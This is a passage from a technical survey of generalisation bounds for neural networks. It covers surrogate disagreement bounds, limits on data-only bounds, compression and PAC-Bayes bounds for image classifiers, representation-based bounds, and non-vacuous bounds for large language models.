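5. It remains to bound how often new inputs exceed thresholds that every training input satisfies. There are 2L + 1 thresholds, and rounding each one up to a whole number between 1 and m leaves at most m^(2L+1) combinations, which a union bound can cover.

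Unlike the naive approach, this argument doesn't require counting the class that contains f, only the possible networks g and the combinations of thresholds. For 19 layers, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the term for new inputs that fall outside the thresholds is 8 ln(2m^(2L+1)/δ)/m, or about 0.07. A guarantee of a few percent would need more data, but this term is tiny compared with the rest of the bound. One can also ignore a few unusual training images when setting the thresholds, by adding a term proportional to their share of the training set.

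The result has the same main term as before, Δ, which is the capacity from Theorem 4.1 of Arora and colleagues divided by m, with logarithms included. If every training example has a margin above γ, the gap of f is at most of order Δ, whereas the older bound for g was of order √Δ. This is an improvement if Δ is below 1. But the most favourable count for seven layers of VGG-19 is 830,000 numbers, which with 50,000 images gives a Δ of about 17 before any of the omitted factors. The theorem also keeps the condition ρ ≥ 3L and has an unspecified constant. Grønlund and colleagues have therefore transferred the bound to f, but it is vacuous for the network on which Arora and colleagues measured it.

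This doesn't conflict with the example of Nagarajan and Kolter. For linear classifiers, the bound of Grønlund and colleagues depends on the same ratio of lengths and margin as the classical one. In the example with reversed noise, the bound is about 0.89 · ln m, which is 9.6 for 50,000 examples if the constant is 1. This bound for f is valid but vacuous.

### Measuring the disagreement on new data

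All the approaches so far use only the training set. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead sets aside some inputs that neither f nor a surrogate sees in training, and counts how often the two networks disagree on them. Because the inputs are new to both, the observed disagreement rate is an ordinary estimate of the true rate. The paper bounds the true rate using the exact formula for binomial probabilities, then adds this bound to the surrogate's error bound to bound the error of f. The result does not depend on the complexity of f, and the inputs need no labels.

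In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the classifier without noise weights never errs, and it disagrees with the trained classifier f on about 1 new input in 25,000. A large enough unlabelled sample is therefore enough to show that f has a tiny error.

Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) for CIFAR-10. Their surrogates included a network of the same architecture, trained on a random part of the training data and tested on the rest, and a compressed network with a code-length bound.

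Bazinet and colleagues also calculated two bounds for f that need no surrogate. One is a norm-based bound from 2023. The other is a bound by Than and Phan (2025) that divides the input space into regions. Bazinet and colleagues describe the original version as vacuous, so they modified it by using the held-out inputs to choose the regions. The table gives the average bounds on the error of f, at 99% confidence.

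| Bound on f | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate with a code-length bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate with a sample-compression bound | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Than and Phan, modified | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Norm-based | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Measured test error of f | 0.50% | 5.84% |

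The surrogate bounds are all well below the 90% error of random guessing. The modified bound of Than and Phan is only just below that level on MNIST and isn't below it on CIFAR-10, and its value hardly differs between an easy task and a much harder one.

In the code-length result for CIFAR-10, the surrogate has a test error of about 15% and a bound of about 20%, and its disagreement with f adds another 15 points. The sum is loose because it counts an image twice whenever the surrogate is wrong and f is right, once as an error and once as a disagreement. Since f is wrong on about 6% of the images, the two networks must disagree on at least about 9%. With this surrogate, the bound could not fall below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

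The surrogate's code is also only about 0.03 kilobytes long because it describes a small correction, not a whole image classifier. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the surrogate on half of the training set, then learned the correction from the other half. This is legitimate because the first half, like the helper string, is fixed before the remaining data come in. But the correction barely improved the network, so the result is close to an ordinary test of a network trained on half the data. The surrogate with the best bound also gets that bound from an ordinary test set.

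For CIFAR-10, the method set aside 9,000 training images to measure disagreement. With their labels, the same images would directly bound the error of f at roughly 7.4%, less than half the best figure in the table. The method is therefore most useful when inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce.

Bazinet and colleagues also tried a case closer to this, classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They treated 85% of the training data as unlabelled and certified two language models trained on the task, DistilBERT and GPT-2. For each surrogate, they started from the same pretrained model, froze its weights and trained only a small correction, partly on the answers of the model to be certified. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with test losses of 0.012 and 0.010. They also compared the two models with versions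 stored at 4 bits per weight, and could guarantee that the error rates differ by at most about 2 points. The 4-bit versions had no non-vacuous code-length bound of their own, so this comparison guarantees only that compression did little harm.

### Why no bound from the network and the data is always tight

Gastpar and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, rules out a formula that is always accurate without new inputs when the VC dimension is large compared with the number of examples. If a formula that uses no new inputs is accurate for simple learning methods that favour the true function, it must fail for about half of all combinations of a labelling and a method that fits the training data.

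A margin bound can be large even when the generalisation gap is zero. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a plane through the centre separates two classes, and the learning method outputs exactly that plane whenever it fits the data. The gap is then zero, but some training points will lie very close to the plane, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

The same thing happens with a code-length bound. Suppose the function class shatters 100,000 inputs, and we train on 50,000 examples from them. With two labels and zero training error, the bound is non-vacuous only if the description of the learned function is shorter than about 36,000 bits. There are 2^100,000 ways to label the inputs but fewer than 2^36,100 descriptions that short, so fewer than one labelling in 2^63,000 can have a non-vacuous bound, whichever code is fixed in advance. If the true labelling is one of the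 others and the method outputs it, the bound is vacuous although the generalisation gap is zero.

Knowing the learning algorithm as well doesn't always help. Gastpar and colleagues study functions that multiply each input number by a fixed coefficient, add up the products and take the remainder after division by 11. Any two such functions differ on 10/11 of all inputs. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, several functions fit the examples and the algorithm must choose one. Its error is 0 if it chooses the right function and 10/11 otherwise. Even with a complete description of the algorithm, every estimate of its error is off by about 0.45 with a probability of more than 0.4, which is little better than tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 10/11.

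A small compression bound therefore depends on training on real data finding functions with short descriptions in the chosen code, which the theorem behind the bound doesn't assume. Gastpar and colleagues make a similar point about a 2017 PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST, whose small value relies on an unstated assumption about which weights stochastic gradient descent finds. Such an assumption can hold for photographs but not for random labels, and one can check it by compressing the network and calculating the bound.

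These limits don't apply to the method of Bazinet and colleagues, because it uses inputs from outside the training set. Gastpar and colleagues regard a check on held-out data as an after-the-fact measurement that gives little insight into why a method generalises. The disagreement bound is open to the same criticism, because it can certify that f behaves like a simpler network but doesn't explain why training made the two alike.

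## Bounds from the code length of compressed image classifiers

Arora and colleagues estimate how far one could compress a network. One can also compress the network with the tools engineers use to fit networks onto phones, and put its compressed size in bits into the code-length bound. This needs no stability analysis, but for 50,000 images in ten classes the compressed file must be smaller than about 20 kilobytes for the bound to be non-vacuous.

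### PAC-Bayes bounds

A code can waste bits on detail that makes no difference. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, there is no point in paying for its third decimal place. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this cost by covering a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. A second distribution P, the prior, must be fixed independently of the training data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

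kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is large when the trained weights are much less likely under P than under Q. On the left, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) compares two error rates q and p. The bound is the largest true error p that the inequality allows. The usual square-root bound follows from 2(p − q)² ≤ kl(q‖p), but the exact formula is tighter when errors are small.

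If Q always picks the same network h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)). For a prior derived from a code this is K ln 2, so the code-length bound is a special case. A broader Q lowers the charge. Suppose P and Q are Gaussian, with variances λ and s for some weight that training moved from w₀ to w. That weight adds

½ · (s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s))

to the KL divergence. If the weight has moved by one standard deviation of the prior, and the network tolerates noise as broad as the prior, the charge is 0.5 nats. If the network tolerates only a hundredth of that noise, the charge is 4.6 nats. A weight that hardly moves and tolerates the full noise costs almost nothing, however many such weights there are.

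### The first non-vacuous result

John Langford and Rich Caruana used this idea in the early 2000s for networks with two hidden units, testing how much noise each weight could take on its own. That doesn't work for large networks, where most single weights have a negligible effect. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the bound directly. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Starting from the trained weights, they ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the mean and variance of every weight. They centred the prior on the random weights from before training, so only the change in each weight counted towards the bound.

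| Hidden layers | Weights | √(W/m) | KL divergence, nats | PAC-Bayes bound | Test error of randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 2.9 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 × 600 units | 832,000 | 3.9 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 3 × 600 units | 1,193,000 | 4.7 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 × 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 6.6 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 × 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 2.9 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

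All the networks trained on true labels have bounds well below the 50% error of guessing. The KL divergence in the first row is 5,144 nats, which is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 64 weights. The last true-label network has five times as many weights as the first but only 1.7 times the KL divergence. In the first row, the exact formula gives a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root version would give about 24%.

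The bounds are still five to six times the test error, and they apply to a randomised network that Dziugaite and Roy adjusted to get a small bound. Its training error is almost 3%, while the original network's is close to zero. They report that the original weights stay well inside the region the randomised network covers, so the adjustment did not move to an unrelated solution, although it moved a long way when the labels were random.

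### Pruning, quantising and counting

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, started instead from standard compression software. Their first network was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST with all ten digits as classes. They compressed it in three steps:

1. Pruning set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, which left about 6,500.
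2. Quantisation replaced each remaining weight with one of 16 shared values, so that 4 bits identify the value.
3. Arithmetic coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, stored the gaps between the positions of the remaining weights.

The compressed network takes up 8.1 kilobytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the original weights at 32 bits each. The weight values take up about 3.2 kilobytes, and most of the rest records which weights were kept.

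They then used PAC-Bayes to reduce the number of bits that count towards the bound. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each network that the code can describe, and their randomised network adds noise to each surviving weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the range of weights in the filter. If the 16 values were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 6.7% of the range apart, so a noisy weight could easily have come from the value next to it. The bound doesn't include the bits needed to make distinctions that the noise erases. This lowers the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes, saving about 2.4 bits per surviving weight, and lowers the bound from roughly 54% to 46%.

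ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Zhou and colleagues chose MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, because their method could not give a useful bound for larger ones such as VGG-16. They pruned 67% of its parameters and reached an effective size of 350 kilobytes, with 65% training accuracy. The bound on the error is 96.5%, or 89% when the true class need only be among the top five predictions. Random guessing has error rates of 99.9% and 99.5%. The same method without the noise credit gives a bound of 98.6% for SqueezeNet, which other engineers had already compressed to 0.47 megabytes.

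These guarantees are weak, but they were the first non-vacuous ones for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues estimate that if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy fitted into 30 kilobytes, the bound would nearly match its test error. The formula above gives a bound of about 32%, compared with a test error of 30%.

They also checked that compressibility depends on the labels by training a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Pruning half of the weights barely reduced training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels. Removing many weights is therefore weak evidence of a short description, since a network that has memorised random labels can also lose half of its weights.

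### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues reached far smaller sizes in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, mainly by dropping pruning. They restrict training to a random subspace from the start. The weights are

w = w₀ + R·v,

where w₀ is the random starting point, R is a random matrix and v is a short list of numbers, which is all that training adjusts. A random seed fixed in advance generates w₀ and R, so like Arora and colleagues' helper string they add nothing to the code length. There are also no positions to record.

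The entries of v are then rounded to a few shared values. Training continues so that the network adapts to the rounding, and the shared values are learned at the same time. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so the update for v uses a slope of one instead. For MNIST, v has 1,000 entries with seven possible values each. Arithmetic coding needs at most 2.8 bits per entry, and the table of values and their frequencies takes another 182 bits. The total is about 3,000 bits, or less than 0.4 kilobytes.

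Trying several settings and keeping the best lengthens the code only slightly. Lotfi and colleagues list up to 4 learning rates, 18 lengths for v, 5 numbers of shared values and 2 ways of initialising them. Recording which of these 720 combinations was best takes 10 bits.

The next table shows their bounds at 95% confidence. The training errors are inferred from the size and the bound. The parameter-counting gap is calculated at 32 bits per weight. It uses the networks of Zhou and colleagues for MNIST and ImageNet, and the network behind the bound for the other two datasets. The last column shows what ordinary networks achieve. Its ImageNet figure is for the pruned MobileNet, and the other three are for a ResNet-18 in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

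| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on error | Implied training error | Gap by parameter counting | Ordinary test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | about 4% | 8.9 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | about 32% | 3.8 | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | about 63% | 3.8 | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | about 73% | 3.7 | 40% |

All of these bounds are non-vacuous, whereas bounds based on parameter counts would be vacuous by a wide margin. When Lotfi and colleagues kept their quantisation and coding but used pruning instead of a random subspace, the MNIST bound rose to 47.9% and the CIFAR-10 bound to 100%, so the random subspace accounts for most of the improvement.

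On CIFAR-10, a 1.2-kilobyte description adds about 26 points to the training error in the bound, so the network behind the 58.2% must misclassify about a third of its own training images, as the training error column shows. A longer v would fit the images better, but the extra bits would raise the bound by more than the lower training error would reduce it. The bound therefore applies to a much worse classifier than the ones people use, which again leaves the whole problem of relating that classifier to the original network.

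The network for CIFAR-10 is also small, with about 63,000 weights by my count of its layers.

Lotfi and colleagues varied the network's width and got the best bound when it had only slightly more parameters than there were training images. Wider versions shrank by a larger factor, but their compressed files were still bigger. Like bounds from parameter counting, these bounds therefore don't reflect the improvement that greater width usually brings.

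The bounds depend on structure in the data. With shuffled labels, they are 100% whatever the length of v. With shuffled pixels, a convolutional network loses its advantage over a fully connected one of the same size. The best model also compresses the labels. Writing out the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels takes 20.3 kilobytes, but the model and the corrections for its mistakes together take 8.6 kilobytes.

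### Letting part of the data choose the prior

A prior only has to be independent of the examples used to calculate the bound, so one can split the training set, choose the prior with the first part and calculate the bound on the second. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes this method, which replaces m in the bound with the size of the second part and measures the training error on that part. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) avoids the split by choosing the prior with a procedure whose output hardly depends on any single example.

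Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, show that a nonvacuous bound can require a prior that depends on the training data. They adapt Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example to 100 training points and shrink the step size from 1 to 1/100, so the noise in the first few points dominates the final weights. That noise can't be predicted without the data, so even the best data-independent prior, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, gives a vacuous bound on average. A prior chosen using the first 24 points gives a bound of about 0.15.

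For real networks, they centred the prior on weights trained on the first part of the data, and the randomised network on weights trained on all of it. This gave a bound of about 11% on MNIST, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues. When they trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to minimise the bound directly, the randomised network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. Ordinary training gave an error of 16%.

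Lotfi and colleagues also tried their subspace method with w₀ trained on part of the data instead of drawn at random. This lowered the bound from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, from 94.6% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet, but each time the best length for v was zero. For CIFAR-10, this means they trained a network on 40,000 images and, without adjusting it further, measured its error on the other 10,000. This is an ordinary held-out test, for which Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.2 points at 95% confidence.

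They conclude that the data-dependent bounds in earlier work explain little about why learning succeeded, because a plain held-out bound on the prior alone matched or beat them. The data-dependent bounds don't account for the learning that went into the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a held-out test "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes", but they see data-dependent priors as a way to study how training depends on its data. Their bound also covers a network trained on all the examples, which a held-out test of the prior does not, but the held-out test is the better choice for anyone who only wants a small bound.

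Pretraining on a different dataset is a more informative case. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, described the change needed for CIFAR-10 in 1.0 kilobytes, and got a bound of 35.1%. The 1.0 kilobytes account for everything the network learned from CIFAR-10, but not for what it had learned from ImageNet.

### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, the random-label experiments only rule out theories that penalise the size of the hypothesis class, and the decades-old code-length and PAC-Bayes bounds have no such penalty. A model that can fit anything may still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions when they fit the data.

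Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but, like a deep network, can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson also reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels and still predicts reasonably well.

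The numerical results give this view less support. Wilson cites the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 to show that the bounds can be "surprisingly tight", but that result uses a data-dependent prior and a correction of length zero. The 2022 paper, which Wilson co-authored, warns against reading such figures as explanations. Without the data-dependent prior, the bound is 58.2%, for a network that misclassifies a third of its training images.

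One objection is that these bounds limit the error of a specially trained or compressed network without explaining why ordinary training finds a compressible one. Those who calculated the bounds mostly concede this. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether stochastic gradient descent tends to find solutions surrounded by many equally good ones, and Zhou and colleagues don't know which properties of networks make them so easy to prune. In Lotfi and colleagues' results, compressibility implies generalisation, but they make no claim about the reverse.

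Wilson's partial answer is that good, simple solutions take up a larger share of the space of weights as a network grows, so almost any method that fits the data will find one. Wilson cites an experiment that drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. The subspace bounds are also consistent with this. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% when every step used the whole training set, so the randomness of the usual algorithm seems to matter little. But Wilson says it is an open question why larger models are biased towards simpler solutions, and a bound that takes the short description as given can't answer it.

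### Measuring description length during training

A network may have a much shorter description than compression software finds. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead estimate the description length from the training run. They imagine a sender who has the training labels and a receiver who has only the images. Both know the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

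1. The sender transmits the first block of labels at full price, which is 3.3 bits per label for ten classes.
2. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block using this network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one to which it gave 0.99 costs almost nothing.
4. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels.

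The receiver can now train the final network, so the message must in some sense contain it. The prequential regret is the length of the whole message minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed because the network had to be learned. Yang, Shi and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights under the best code for weights produced by this training procedure. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels a high enough probability, which nobody can check directly for a real network.

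They used 40 blocks of growing size to calculate the regret for 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, which varied in depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout. The regret's linear correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. The best competing measure, which combines information in the weights and in the hidden layers, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. For 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation was again above 0.9. Three of these 99 networks had a negative regret, which can't be a description length, but those three had barely learned the training set.

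The correlation is not very surprising, because the network that predicts each block has not been trained on that block. The message length therefore measures performance on a series of held-out tests within the training data.

The accompanying guarantee is also vacuous for every network. It covers a fixed test set, and its code has to specify the weights and which examples were in the training set. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the training set takes about 39,000 bits. If a network is right on every training image and wrong on every test image, a random split of the 60,000 images would separate the right answers from the wrong ones this cleanly with a probability of about 1 in 2^39,000. The bound excludes only events rarer than that, so it always allows a test error of 100%. The regret is a good predictor of which network generalises better, but it does not yet give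 a useful bound.

### Bounds from representations

Göring and colleagues leave the weights out of the bound altogether. They look at the representation, the list of numbers that a network passes to its last layer, and classify a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar representations. They divide the training set into five parts, train a network on four of them, and bound the error of the network trained on all five by the sum of three terms:

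- how often the vote is wrong on the part left out,
- how often the vote disagrees with the network trained on four parts,
- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on unlabelled images.

For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the three rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The bound, including the allowance for chance, is 12.4%, while the test error is 4.3%. The next table compares their best bounds with those from code length.

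| Dataset | Code length, prior without data | Code length, prior from part of the data | Representations | Test error of the network in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The fair comparison is with the middle column, since both methods test a network on data it has not seen. The two methods give similar results there, although the networks differ. The representation bound has the advantage that it applies to the ordinary network trained on all the data.

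But the vote makes the bound looser. Whenever the network trained on four parts is wrong, either the vote is also wrong or the two disagree. The network's error on the part left out is therefore at most the sum of the first two rates, and measuring that error directly would give a smaller bound with the same data.

Göring and colleagues trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with an extra penalty that pushed the representations of images in the same class apart. The networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing. Grouping similar images together in the representation therefore seems to be part of what separates learning from memorising.

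They also suggest why bounds based on weights are so loose. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of an 18-layer residual network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, but the vote on the equally noisy representations was still right 84% of the time. The last layer is the fragile part, and a PAC-Bayes bound grows with the precision needed to protect it. They leave open how stochastic gradient descent builds such robust representations.

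## Why parameter counting is a serious rival again for language models

VGG-19 has about 400 parameters for each training image, and compression bounds for image classifiers are useful only because they greatly reduce that ratio. For language models, the ratio is reversed. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With that much data, a bound that counts a few bits for each weight can be non-vacuous without any clever compression.

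The number 20 comes from measurements of how the loss depends on size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* uses the approximation

loss = E + A/W^α + B/m^β,

where E is the unpredictability of text itself, m now counts training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes about 6Wm arithmetic operations. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best use of a larger budget is to increase W and m in the same proportion, and W/m stays near 1/20. Developers who expect to run a model very often train a smaller one for longer, which gives even more tokens per parameter.

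If each token counted as one independent example and the loss lay between 0 and 1, writing down the weights at 32 bits each would bound the generalisation gap by 0.75, and at 4 bits each by 0.26. For VGG-19 the same formula gave 67. The bound is also the same for every model size, because a model with 100 times the weights trains on 100 times the text. The VC dimension still gives no useful bound here, because for Transformers it has extra factors of depth and a logarithm.

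But neither assumption holds for language models, because the tokens of a text depend on each other and the usual loss has no upper limit.

### Documents as examples, and prediction smoothing

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the dependence between tokens by treating a whole document as one example. Documents can be independent draws even though the tokens within them are not. The loss on a document is the average of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. A loss of 4.35 bits is about what guessing uniformly among 20 tokens would give.

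A model that gives the right token a probability of 10⁻³⁰ loses about 100 bits on it, and nothing stops the probability from being smaller still. Hoeffding's inequality needs a limited range. Prediction smoothing creates one by mixing the model's probabilities with uniform guessing:

p = (1 − α) · p_model + α/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). With α = 0.1 that is 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. With α = 0.01 the mixing costs only 0.015 bits, but the limit rises to 22.3. One can pick the best α after training, since recording the choice takes only a few bits.

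Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach still has the same problem as with VGG-19. Lotfi and colleagues therefore compressed their models heavily. Their method, SubLoRA, combines the random subspace that worked for image classifiers with LoRA, which changes a large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin ones. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens.

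| Model | Bound, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training, rounded and coded afterwards | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound for the compressed model is non-vacuous, but the model is poor and often produces ungrammatical text. Larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, although only the smallest model was thoroughly tuned.

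### Tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead. Suppose a fixed model reads a text one token at a time. The text so far determines the true distribution of the next token, and with it the model's expected loss. The actual loss can differ from the expected loss by an amount that depends on the earlier tokens, but given those tokens, the average difference is zero.

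The running total of such differences is a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler may change the stakes after every round but can't make the next round favourable. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to these totals, so the formula keeps its old form with m as the number of tokens:

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ · √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

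K is again the number of bits that describe the model, and Δ is the range of the smoothed loss. A further refinement adds a small output layer that chooses α separately for each token, so predictions are smoothed less where high confidence is justified.

The left side of the bound is the expected loss when every context in the training data is kept and only the next token is drawn again, which is not quite the loss on new text. A model that predicts well after the training contexts and badly after all others would satisfy the bound. And if a context is a famous quotation with only one possible continuation, drawing again gives the same token, so memorising it counts as generalising. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations. They estimated the spread with LLaMA2-7B and found that it remained high even far into a passage. They also found that an approximation of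 the bounded quantity has a correlation of 97.9% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This correlation is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of model sizes.

The restriction matters less in some applications. Biologists who design antibodies start from known sequences and ask a model for changes, which is close to conditioning on training contexts. For a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

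When the description length is spread over billions of tokens, extreme compression no longer gives a better bound. The best bound for a GPT-2 small trained in a compressed form was 7.65 bits, while rounding the weights of the published GPT-2 small gave 7.61. The next table shows the results for published models whose weights the researchers only rounded. Its tokens-per-weight column is based on the text used to calculate the bound, 9 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 1.2 trillion for LLaMA2, which may not be the text the developers trained on.

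| Model | Tokens per weight | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 73 | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 25 | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 12 | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 171 | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 92 | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 17 | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

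These are the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people actually use, and they are essentially parameter-counting bounds. The LLaMA2 models have 2 bits per weight. For the 7-billion model, the formula adds about 6 percentage points for those bits, which implies a training error of about 41%. For the 70-billion model, it adds about 20 points, which implies a training error near 38%. The larger model predicts better, but its bound is worse because its description is ten times as long and the amount of text is the same.

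To check whether a bound of 7.6 bits reflects more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few by counting. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Using two previous tokens raised the bound to 15.3 bits because the table of counts became so long, whereas a GPT-2 that could see only two tokens had a bound of 9.0 bits.

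### The bound at 20 tokens per parameter

Azuma's inequality allows the loss on every token to vary across its full range, but the loss on most tokens varies far less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* replaces Azuma's inequality with a Freedman-style inequality, which uses the variation in the data. For each token, it compares the actual loss with the expected loss under the model's own probabilities, which can be calculated from the model.

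Let C now stand for the length of the model's description per training token, in nats. (In earlier sections C was the capacity term of norm-based bounds.) If the description takes b bits per weight,

C = b · ln 2 · W/m,

plus a negligible term for δ. The bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

The first penalty, C ln V, is the description length multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing. In the second, Σ measures the variation just described. For models at the compute-optimal ratio, the measured values of Σ fit 0.27 + 8,337 · W^(−0.54), which is about 0.39 for a billion weights. The third is the penalty for smoothing. The rounding loss is the increase in training loss from using b bits instead of full precision.

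At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 4 × 0.693/20, or about 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, ln V is 10.8, so the first penalty is 1.5 nats per token. Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 2.8 nats for the same description. The next table includes the other terms for a model with a billion weights, a training loss of 2 nats, and a rounding loss of 0.1 nats at 4 bits and none at higher precision.

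| Bits per weight | C | C ln V | Σ√C | √(2C) | Bound, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.11 | 12.0 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 15.9 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 4.3 |

Uniform guessing loses 10.8 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous. For a compute-optimal model, the bound is vacuous at 32 bits per weight but stops being vacuous at about 19, so the plain 16-bit file is enough for a non-vacuous bound, without finding any structure in the weights.

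The smoothing term is slightly pessimistic. The best α is C/(1 + C), about 0.12 here, which reduces the term from 0.53 nats to 0.42. The guarantee then covers a model that nobody would deploy, because it mixes 12% uniform guessing into every prediction.

The paper tests the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data and intermediate checkpoints. It takes the checkpoints nearest to 20 tokens per parameter and rounds the weights to 4 bits. The largest model failed after rounding, so the results leave it out. For the others, the bound fell as the models grew, in step with the training loss. The variation and the rounding loss shrank with size and together contributed only a fraction of a nat. The first penalty and the smoothing term made up most of the gap and did not change with size, as expected with a fixed number of bits per weight.

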